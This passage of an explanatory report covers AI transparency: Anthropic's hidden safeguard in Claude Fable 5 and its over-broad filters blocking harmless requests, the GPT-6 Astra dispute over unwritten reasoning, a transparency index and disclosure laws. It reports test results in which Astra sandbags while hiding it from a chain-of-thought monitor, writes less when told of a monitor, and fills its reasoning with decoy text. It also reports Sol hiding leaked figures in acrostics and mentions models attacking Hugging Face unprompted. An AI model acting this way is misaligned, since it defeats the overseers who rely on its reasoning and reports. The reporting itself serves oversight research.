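In the API, by contrast, Anthropic blocks a flagged request by default and returns a reason, but programmers can choose to have an Opus model answer instead.

The policy lasted less than 48 hours, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But the restriction itself remained, so the change did not address Howard's objection. Willison welcomed the change but said it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely. Lambert thanked Anthropic for acting quickly but wrote that the change did not fully repair the broken trust.

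Shortly after the new version began operating, Anthropic suspended both models for an unrelated reason. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* dates the suspension to 12 June and attributes it to a US export-control directive. Anthropic later restored access.

### False alarms

Anthropic had warned that making the safeguard visible might bring more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Users were already complaining about the other filters. Lambert wrote on the day of the release that examples were spreading online and that the filters seemed quite sensitive. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

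Anthropic then tightened the cyber filter when it redeployed Fable 5, adding a classifier that, by its own account, flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In August, the company cut biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, so Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

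An 85% cut within two months suggests that the original filter was far broader than necessary, although Anthropic may also have accepted more risk. The problem was easy to see because users could share harmless questions that had triggered the visible notices. But these changes concerned cybersecurity and biology, so they are only indirect evidence about the filter for AI development. That filter covers a narrower subject, and the revised card gives no false alarm rate for it.

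### The safeguard in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

The prominent descriptions of later models no longer mention the safeguard. The summary and introduction of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, describe restrictions in "dual-use domains such as biology and cybersecurity". The card no longer has a section on novel safeguards, which is where the Fable 5 card covered AI development. According to the summary, the cyber filter produces fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but is still more likely to act than Opus 5's.

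Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again names cybersecurity and biology for Fable 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of that model's system card, Mowshowitz writes that Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, "primarily in biology and cybersecurity", and finds no meaningful change in the card's opening section.

None of this establishes that Anthropic has removed the safeguard. "Such as" and "primarily" allow for other safeguards, and Anthropic may have thought that a filter that was new in June didn't need a separate section in September. A customer who builds training software would have to wait for a notice to find out whether the rule still applies.

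### A document or a notice

Anthropic had described the hidden safeguard in a public document. Readers found the passage within hours, and the company changed its policy the next day. Without the passage, outsiders would probably have taken much longer to discover the safeguard, which affected three requests in 10,000 and left no visible trace.

But a company writes one system card for all its users, and each user needs to know about a particular answer. Ready could learn from page 13 that Anthropic weakened some answers, but not whether it had weakened his. Reading the card more closely would not have helped, and may have made him doubt good answers. He could have learned that only from a notice at the moment of use, which would also have let him rephrase the question, switch to another model or report a mistake.

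Users can't learn from a notice alone why a firm restricts a subject, how often the filter acts or how many of its alarms are false. Those facts belong in a document, but the revised card for Fable 5 gives only the reasons. Users who have both notices and a document can check one against the other. If a firm publishes an estimate of 0.03% for the share of traffic a filter affects, and teams doing ordinary machine-learning work find notices on a tenth of their requests, they have evidence that the filter is too broad. Customers couldn't have collected that evidence under the original safeguard, because it acted without notice.

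## The dispute over GPT-6 Astra's architecture, September to November 2026

AI firms had cited safety as a reason to hide a model's architecture. But in September 2026 safety researchers wanted to know more about the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, because of a report that the design let the model do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI uses monitors to read the chains of thought that it hides from users, but they can't read unwritten reasoning.

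### Recurrent depth

Each layer of a transformer works on the results of the layers before it. To use a result from a late layer in an early one, the model has to write a token and read it back in. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long chain of reasoning has to pass through the written text at some point.

A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, has another route. It runs a block of layers several times before it writes a token:

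hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, x)

Here x is the input, f is the block, and hₜ is the list of internal values after t passes. A 20-layer block that runs three times has a depth of 60, because 60 layers of computation run in sequence. At GPT-3's width, the block would have about 36 billion parameters, while 60 separate layers would have 109 billion. The looped model needs less memory, but each token still requires 60 layers of computation.

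Suppose a model has to follow a chain of 50 links, such as who reports to whom in a huge company, and each layer can follow one link. A 20-layer network has to write down at least two names along the way. If it runs its layers three times before answering, it could give the final name immediately, and a monitor would see no intermediate steps. An ordinary 60-layer network could do the same, so total depth matters for monitoring, whether or not it comes from looping. Looping lets a developer add depth by increasing the number of passes, without storing more parameters.

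*AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) describes the method as a way to use less computing power per prompt. That is possible if the model writes less. If looping triples the computation per token but the model needs only a fifth as many tokens, the answer takes 3 × 1/5, or 60%, of the computation it would take without looping. The saving then comes from writing fewer tokens, which leaves less text for a monitor to read.

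### The report, the reply and the release

On Tuesday 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved Astra's performance would also make it reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development" identified the technique as recurrent depth. Researchers use "neuralese" to mean reasoning in a form that people cannot read. Also on 1 September, OpenAI announced that it would deploy Astra with additional chain-of-thought monitoring. Its post did not mention the architecture.

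Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways to work out what happened.

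Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra itself than about the possibility that other firms might copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X before OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. He wrote that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He thought monitoring could become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He also promised to share more details of Astra's architecture.

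Pachocki's figure is reassuring if it is right, because GPT-4 could do little in a single step. But he gave Astra's depth relative to GPT-4's, and OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's number of layers. If SemiAnalysis's figure of 120 layers for GPT-4 is correct, Astra has between 60 and 240 layers.

How OpenAI counts depth also matters. In an ordinary transformer, each layer can use only the results of lower layers, even from earlier tokens, so a chain of unwritten reasoning cannot grow longer from one token to the next. A looped design could let the first pass for a new token use results from the last pass for earlier tokens, so the unwritten chain could lengthen with every token. Pachocki's figure rules this out only if OpenAI counted such paths.

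### What OpenAI has confirmed

Press accounts of OpenAI's position differ. Kahn states as fact that OpenAI used recurrent depth for part of the model, and reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said they had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. Hashim says only that Pachocki did not deny using it, and that OpenAI referred further questions back to his post. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed The Information's reporting and said it had not intentionally made Astra write out less of its reasoning.

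OpenAI was more guarded in its own documents. The data and training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes filtered datasets and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers, but does not name an architecture. In the monitoring section, OpenAI writes that it is "quite confident" that Astra's greater control over its chain of thought is "not differentially due to any architectural changes". That statement could be true whether or not Astra is a looped model.

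OpenAI confirmed that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, lists this among its seven most important points. The report that Astra uses recurrent depth is credible, but these documents neither confirm nor deny it.

### How OpenAI tested Astra

In most of the ordinary tests, OpenAI gives Astra a task and then asks another model, the monitor, a question about Astra's behaviour. The question may be whether a hint changed Astra's answer, which steps Astra took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task. OpenAI introduced the tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, and Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

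The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears, which equals the square of their geometric mean. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases.

OpenAI compared monitors that saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or all of these. The monitor that saw only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer ones. But in one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers while Astra gave a reason in its chain of thought that appeared independent of that opinion, and this problem persisted with longer reasoning.

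A monitor with access only to the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Part of this improvement is real, since Astra more often mentioned in its answers that it had used a hint. But in one test, Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding a leak. Both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Sol hid them in acrostics and image data, while Astra put them in conspicuous blocks of code.

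OpenAI also tested whether Astra could control its chain of thought on request. It paired exam questions with odd instructions, such as to reason only in lowercase letters. In one example, OpenAI told the models not to think about a question while answering it. Astra filled its chain of thought with descriptions of sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. This skill is a warning sign because a model that can control what it writes in its chain of thought can also leave things out. In research on this kind of control published earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor.

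The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests, including one that measured how much mathematics Astra can do without writing any reasoning. It reported the result as a time horizon, which is how long a person would take to solve problems that the model solves 50% of the time.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys an instruction about its reasoning, for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
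| Obeys an instruction about its reasoning (UK institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon in mathematics without written reasoning (UK institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers caught from the chain of thought, when OpenAI told the model to hide them | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

The deliberate wrong answers come from a test of sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. Sandbagging matters because firms use test scores to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI told both models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and each model's score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Astra could hide its sandbagging from a monitor that read only its chain of thought. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system has access to more than the chain of thought, but it caught almost none of the sandbagging by either model on these questions, so this weakness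 existed before Astra.

In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server. The monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack when OpenAI did not tell Astra about the monitor. When OpenAI mentioned the monitor, without asking Astra to evade it, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. A monitor that also checked Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

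OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that needed at least 1,000 tokens of output and told it to solve them secretly while doing programming work. A monitor that saw everything always detected this. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and that the main danger is misbehaviour that needs little reasoning.

These results mostly describe what Astra can do when OpenAI tells it to misbehave. To justify the release, OpenAI relied on evidence that Astra misbehaves less than Sol when not told to. In a simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. The drop is encouraging, but some of it could come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed, because Astra is harder to monitor even when its chain of thought and actions are both visible. However, OpenAI's examples of serious flags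 include actions such as deleting data without permission, which are harder to miss than a concealed motive.

### Did looping cause the decline?

A looped architecture would be a natural explanation for Astra's results in mathematics. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, an independent test, estimated a time horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes, close to the UK institute's figure. Its researchers had earlier predicted that models would reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade. They found that Astra did much better on tasks that need many sequential steps, such as following a chain of look-ups. Extra depth should help with those tasks in particular.

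But the numbers don't fit a simple explanation based on depth alone. By the UK institute's figures, Astra's time horizon is almost nine times Sol's, while Pachocki put Astra's depth at no more than twice GPT-4's. Doubling the depth might make many new problems solvable, or Astra's training might help it use each layer better. The institute also warned that Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems before, which would inflate the estimate.

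Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats the claims about Astra's architecture as rumours and questions whether looping has anything to do with hidden chains of thought. His caution is justified, because a looped model can still write long, clear reasoning if its training rewards that, and an ordinary model can learn to write very little. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying on the day of release that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". That ability would be worrying whatever the architecture.

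OpenAI's explanation in the system card is incomplete. The company was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training. It found that Astra's control over its reasoning grew especially during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models, and was still investigating why. It denied that architecture was responsible for this control, but in that passage it did not say the same about Astra's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, even though it found that the two had increased together.

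### The November study

On 10 November OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), with Pachocki among its senior authors. The study examines how monitorability is affected by pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models. The researchers measured how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control the chain of thought it writes, both of which should make it harder to monitor.

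OpenAI found that models reason better without writing out a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text more accurately. Some changes to the architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor by reading their chain of thought as they become more intelligent.

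This is consistent with what Pachocki wrote in September. He expected monitoring to get harder for reasons that did not depend on architecture, and the study identifies three such reasons: better prediction, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. The study also links control over the chain of thought to training and data, which is consistent with the system card's narrower statement.

But Pachocki's reply did not fully answer the critics. They feared that a new architecture would let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and OpenAI's researchers found that some architectures have this effect. The summary of the study does not specify which changes did so, or how much of Astra's improvement came from each cause, so it does not settle the question about looping.

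### What the 2025 paper asked developers to report

Pachocki's critics were citing a warning from a 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that Pachocki had co-written. The paper describes monitoring of the chain of thought as a fragile opportunity that new architectures, among other things, could end. Its other co-authors include Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who was also alarmed by the report about Astra.

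The paper says a model might write down its reasoning because it needs to for a hard task, or simply because it tends to. The tendency can disappear with training, so the need is a firmer basis for monitoring, although a deeper network has less need to write its reasoning down.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create good tests of monitorability, publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, and consider the results when deciding whether to train or release a model. They suggested, for example, that a developer might consider whether to go ahead with a new architecture that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and record the decision in the system card if it released the model.

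OpenAI built the tests, gave away most of the datasets and published unflattering results at length, including examples of Astra fooling its monitors. It also explained why it released Astra anyway. It promised not to accept further decline beyond a certain limit unless it had new ways to show that its models were well aligned, but it did not specify the limit there.

Whether OpenAI also owed readers an account of the architecture depends on how one reads the example. Astra still has a chain of thought that monitors can often use, so on a strict reading the suggestion does not apply. Adler's talk of a red line is then too strong, at least if it refers to the paper, which recommends that developers weigh such a decision but does not forbid it. But the suggestion was meant to let outsiders see when a firm had traded legible reasoning for performance. If OpenAI did adopt recurrent depth, a record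 of how it weighed that choice would have served this purpose. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, adds that under the EU's code of practice, the account requested in the paper becomes a report to the EU AI Office, which the public does not automatically see.

### Disclosing the design or the measurements

The measurements are more useful than the architecture for judging whether monitors work on Astra. Knowing that a model is looped does not show whether it will admit in its chain of thought that it is cheating. OpenAI's tests measure this directly, and they would have revealed the decline even if training alone had caused it. The test results also give competitors little help in building a similar model.

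However, outsiders have to take most of the measurements on trust. Users see summaries of the reasoning, and the UK institute found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated cyber tasks. Apollo Research, another outside tester, had two days with a version of Astra whose chain of thought it could read. It had no such access to Sol, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5. The UK institute did not have time to test directly whether Astra evades monitors while working as an agent.

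Measurements also cover only the tasks that somebody thought to test. Information about the architecture can set a limit that holds for every task, because a model can't carry out 1,000 steps in sequence without writing if its network allows only 200. This limit would be most useful for future models, since outsiders could see how far a firm had moved towards unwritten reasoning before anyone had tested the model. It is not enough on its own, because a model can learn to do more within the same depth, as Astra did in mathematics.

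The usual reasons for secrecy have some merit here. Looping may save OpenAI money, and the details of how to train such a model at this scale would be useful to a rival. There is also a safety argument for silence, because critics fear that other firms would follow, and confirming that looping works in a leading model would encourage them. That argument became much weaker on 1 September, when every competitor could read about the technique. Academic researchers had already published models of this general kind, which Korbak and colleagues cited in their warning.

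OpenAI could disclose GPT-6 Astra's opaque serial depth, the fact that matters for monitoring, without publishing the rest of the design. Redwood Research proposes tracking this measure, which is roughly the longest chain of computation a model can run without passing through readable text. Pachocki's "factor of two" was a rough version of this figure, without a definition or a public baseline. An absolute number, with the counting method stated, would show whether hidden reasoning can build up from token to token. It would not reveal the model's width, its number of experts or how OpenAI trained it, and a government tester could check it in confidence.

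## Transparency scores and disclosure laws, 2023 to 2026

The disputes over GPT-4, Claude Fable 5 and Astra each concerned one firm's decisions. Since October 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have put the same questions to many firms for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (A foundation model is a large, general model, such as GPT-4, that people build products on.) Over the same period, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require some disclosures.

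### How the index works

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no items, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern what happens afterwards, such as monitoring and rules for users. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 firms to report on their leading models. Seven did, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two people scored each item separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Firms could then object or add information, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

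Some items are scored strictly. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows that a firm gets the point for basic model properties only if it discloses all of them, including model size to one significant figure. OpenAI did not get the point for o3 because the only properties it had fully disclosed were the types of input and output. The training compute item requires a figure such as 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the system prompt item requires the full wording.

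Other points are easy to earn. OpenAI earned the point for reasoning text by showing summaries and explaining why it hides the rest. A firm can earn the point about legal protection for outside researchers by stating that it offers none. The index therefore measures how much a firm discloses, so a careless firm that admitted everything would score well.

### Why the three averages are hard to compare

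The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The researchers changed their method in both 2024 and 2025, so the rise and fall may not mean that firms became much more open and then less so.

The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index used only information that was already public. For the 2024 edition, firms wrote their own reports and could include facts they had never published. The index prompted them to disclose new information on an average of 16.6 items each. If each addition earned a point, these disclosures would account for about four-fifths of the 21-point rise in the average score.

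The 2025 edition kept nine items unchanged, made 36 by modifying, splitting or merging older ones, and added 55 new ones. Many items also became harder to satisfy. For example, one older item gave a point for any clear description of several things a model could do, while its replacement requires a list of the abilities the firm specifically trained for.

The set of firms scored also changed. The four scored for the first time in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 points, and without them the 2025 average would be about 49. Stanford CRFM says the share of invited firms that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%. This matters because reports compiled by the researchers score about half as high as those the firms write. One reason is that outsiders cannot include unpublished facts.

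The average score of the six firms that appear in all three editions rose from about 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025, even though the later items were harder. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 41 points and Amazon gained 27, but OpenAI lost 13 and Meta lost 23.

The best evidence of growing secrecy comes from facts that firms stopped disclosing, because it does not depend on how transparency is scored. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named none in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and its training compute in 2024, then withheld both for its next model. Meta disclosed the type of chip it used for Llama 4 but stopped disclosing the number. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google was so late with its documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned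 it.

### Who discloses what

Wan and colleagues publish subtotals for groups of items and the number of firms that earned certain points. Together, these are enough to work out who scored on each of the main design items:

| Firm | 2023 score | 2025 score | Weights | Basic properties | Detailed architecture | Training compute | Safeguards, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 95 | Open | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
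| Writer | – | 72 | Closed | Yes | No | Yes | 5 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | Open | Yes | Yes | No | 5 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | Closed | No | No | No | 5 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | Closed | No | No | No | 5 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | Closed | No | No | No | 5 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | Closed | No | No | No | 5 |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | Open | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 | Open | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | Open | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
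| Mistral | – | 18 | Closed | No | No | No | 4 |
| Midjourney | – | 14 | Closed | No | No | No | 2 |
| xAI | – | 14 | Closed | No | No | No | 2 |

The five firms that scored on detailed architecture are the same five that have open weights. Publishing the weights revealed the architecture. Among the closed firms, only Writer, which sells models to businesses, disclosed even the basic properties.

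Only IBM and Writer scored on training compute. DeepSeek did not, although readers can calculate the figure for V3, the model underneath R1, from its published size and data. The index gives credit for direct statements, so it can understate how much an expert can find out.

The safeguards column covers five items on protection around the model, such as filters against attacks and guidance for programmers. The firms differ more in the evidence they publish that their safeguards work. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of the safeguards they train into their models.

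AI21 Labs, Anthropic and IBM scored on both the system prompt and the reasoning text. OpenAI scored only on the reasoning text, and Mistral scored on neither. Google, Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI scored on at least one of the two, but their subtotals do not show which.

### Does competition explain the scores?

Some firms explained why they withheld information. Anthropic gave the same answer on 27 of the 100 items, saying that the information is proprietary and that the company withholds it "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". A stock answer may not reflect much thought about each item, but the absence of safety as a reason is notable because Anthropic has cited it for other restrictions.

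Google's reasons were more specific. It withheld its training compute because this figure, combined with others, could reveal its approach to competitors and help "bad actors" reverse-engineer the model. The first half of this is correct, as the rule used earlier for GPT-3 shows. If Google disclosed that it had used 5 × 10²⁵ operations and 15 trillion tokens, anyone could calculate the number of active parameters:

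5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 15 trillion) ≈ 560 billion

The second half is weaker, because Google did not explain what attack this number would make possible. For training data, it cited the risk of data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful text where a developer will collect it. That risk is a good reason to hide an exact list of sources but hardly applies to the total amount of data, which Google also withheld.

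In the table, Amazon, Google and OpenAI earned no points for information about the model and full marks for safeguards. Firms worried about competitors would likely score this way, since rivals can learn little from safeguards. But firms worried about safety could score the same way, because the safeguard items require only a general description, which gives an attacker almost no help.

Firms that sell mainly to other businesses average 68 points, while those that serve both businesses and consumers average 30. The exception is Amazon, which sells mainly to businesses but scored 39. Wan and colleagues suggest that a company building on a model takes on some of the model's risks and so demands more information. IBM advertises its models on this basis.

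IBM may also disclose more about its Granite model with 8 billion parameters because few rivals would want to copy a model of that size. IBM estimated that the model cost $10 million in all, including $2 million for the final run of the first training stage. The models that outside estimates rank highest in training compute are also the ones with the least information about it. The index cannot show whether competition or safety explains this pattern, which is equally consistent with both, because a better design is worth more to a rival and a more capable model can do more harm.

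Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, and all score between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues found no evidence that the firms coordinate their disclosures. They think the firms want to avoid a very low score but have no incentive to earn a high one. On this view, a big firm discloses about as much as its peers do, regardless of the merits of disclosing a given item.

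Competition alone does not explain the scores of DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba. They gave their models away, yet they average 30, below the closed firms' average of 35. (The paper also gives an average of 25.3 for the three, which does not match their individual scores.) They lost some points for not disclosing training data, which copyright lawsuits give firms a reason to withhold. DeepSeek also scored zero on both usage data and monitoring after release. A rival would gain little from a procedure for reporting misuse, so a lack of effort or of outside pressure explains those omissions better than competition does.

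All these comparisons are based on 13 firms, and the groups overlap. IBM and AI21 Labs count as both open and business-focused, so the averages can't show whether openness or business focus matters more. The scores also describe models chosen in May 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 (Stanford CRFM, 2025), all of which the firms have since replaced.

### Longer documents, with less about the design

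The GPT-4 report of 2023 was 98 pages long, and the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 was 319. Most of the added pages cover tests and risks, and such documents still omit the size and architecture of the leading closed models.

How transparent such a card looks depends on which disclosures the scorer weights most. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) gave 45% of its score to safety evaluations and critical risks and only 4% to architecture, so a firm can score very well on it while saying nothing about how it built the model. It gave xAI around 80%, while the index gave the firm 14 points out of 100.

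Other differences contribute to that gap. The index scored Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed Grok 4.1, by which time xAI had begun to publish fuller safety documents. Mamirov's team also had three language models search the web and vote on whether each subject was covered in detail, only mentioned or absent. This method cost under $3 for 50 models, but it may be too generous. When Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent for a similar job, it found useful facts that people had missed, but also material that only seemed relevant.

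Facts are also hard to find in these documents. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face model cards, including 97 for usage information. A buyer comparing two models on one point may have to read both cards in full.

In the 2025 index, no firm earned the point for reporting how many test questions appeared in its training data. OpenAI had discussed this problem for both GPT-3 and GPT-4. To earn the point, a firm must report a result for every capability test, so a firm that checks only some of them does not earn it. Still, readers cannot tell how far high scores reflect memorization.

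### Europe: separate answers for the public, customers and regulators

As the form in the code of practice shows, the EU's AI Act entitles business customers to a rough description of a model's architecture and size, and lets the AI Office, the EU regulator for these models, request more detail. The public is entitled only to a summary of the training data.

Even so, the public can learn something new from this summary. For example, the Commission's template has companies list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken from them. On this point, the law overrides part of Google's argument about data poisoning. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 confirms that the company collected user data for training and describes the circumstances, such as when a user sends feedback.

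Much of this may not be new. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows that Anthropic had already named its main sources of data for Claude 4, including web pages, paid contractors and users who had opted in, which earned it a point. OpenAI named several sources for o3 but got no point because it left its methods unclear. A compulsory template should make the biggest difference for firms like OpenAI.

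The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Act allows the Commission to impose fines from 2 August 2026, of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. This extension covers OpenAI's o3 but not GPT-5, which OpenAI released five days after the duties began.

Firms can show compliance by signing the code or in some other way. Wan and colleagues list seven of their 13 firms as full signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only part of it, and five firms, including Meta and DeepSeek, did not sign. Signatories scored 11 points higher on average, though Mistral, a full signatory, scored 18. The code is unlikely to have caused the difference, because the researchers were already collecting the reports when the Commission published it.

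Training compute also affects how much a firm has to tell the AI Office. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to the most advanced group, whose developers have extra safety duties. GPT-4 passed that mark in 2023, according to the estimate based on SemiAnalysis's figures. Firms have to notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold, but outsiders usually have to rely on estimates to check whether it has.

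### California, New York and Illinois

American state laws concentrate on safety procedures and require much less disclosure about design. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The law does not require them to publish the model's parameter count or architecture.

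A firm may make the redactions needed to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of information removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Unlike readers of the GPT-4 report, readers of such a framework should at least be able to see which reason applies to each omission.

Other information goes only to the state. Charnock and colleagues note that large developers must send quarterly summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

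New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a published framework and confidential quarterly summaries. The Paypers, a trade news site, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers will have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Auditors could check claims in a framework that readers cannot verify themselves.

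These laws depend heavily on documents that the firms write themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 firms' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A firm that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

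Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A more serious problem is that many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. California can fine a firm up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a commitment that the firm "may consider" something is hard to violate. The fine also gives firms a reason to promise less. Some firms had already weakened their commitments without explaining why.

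### Who may learn what about one model

Suppose a large American developer sells a closed model with 2.4 trillion parameters in Europe and California, and has signed the EU code. The laws entitle different people to very different answers:

| Who is asking | Parameter count | Safety filters | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Nothing | A general account of safeguards, with redactions | A summary of the catastrophic risk assessments, with redactions |
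| A European company that builds on the model | "More than 1 trillion" | As for the public | As for the public |
| The EU AI Office | 2.4 trillion, on request | The safeguards described in the firm's safety report | The evaluations in that report |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing | Only what the quarterly summaries of internal risks contain | As for filters |
| A British government tester | Whatever the firm agrees to share | As for the parameter count | As for the parameter count |

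The European company has no special right to learn how often the filters block harmless requests, which may be the figure it most needs as a buyer. Laws about catastrophic risk do not require firms to disclose this rate because a false alarm is only an inconvenience.

The UK AI Security Institute has no legal right to information from AI firms, but it has learned more about OpenAI's filters than any law would give the public. OpenAI shared that information by agreement and could stop doing so. The EU's AI Office has a legal right to receive documents, but that does not guarantee that anyone will test the claims in them.

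### Models that firms use internally

A firm can use a new model internally for months before selling it. During that time, the model may write training code, produce data for its successor or help test that successor. Charnock and colleagues argue that the public and regulators need to know about such uses, because a flawed or sabotaged model could pass its faults on to the next one. Their argument also covers models that customers can use, since selling a model does not make its internal use safer.

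They propose that firms report every 90 days, or sooner if something important changes, and suggest starting with four questions:

- What worrying behaviour does the firm monitor, and how will it respond?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to the training system does a human expert review, and how?

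None of these disclosures includes a parameter count or an architecture. Even in the full list of proposed disclosures, the only design details are ones such as whether an internal model is a smaller version of a public one. This suggests a firm could give regulators much of what they need to oversee it and still keep its most valuable design secrets.

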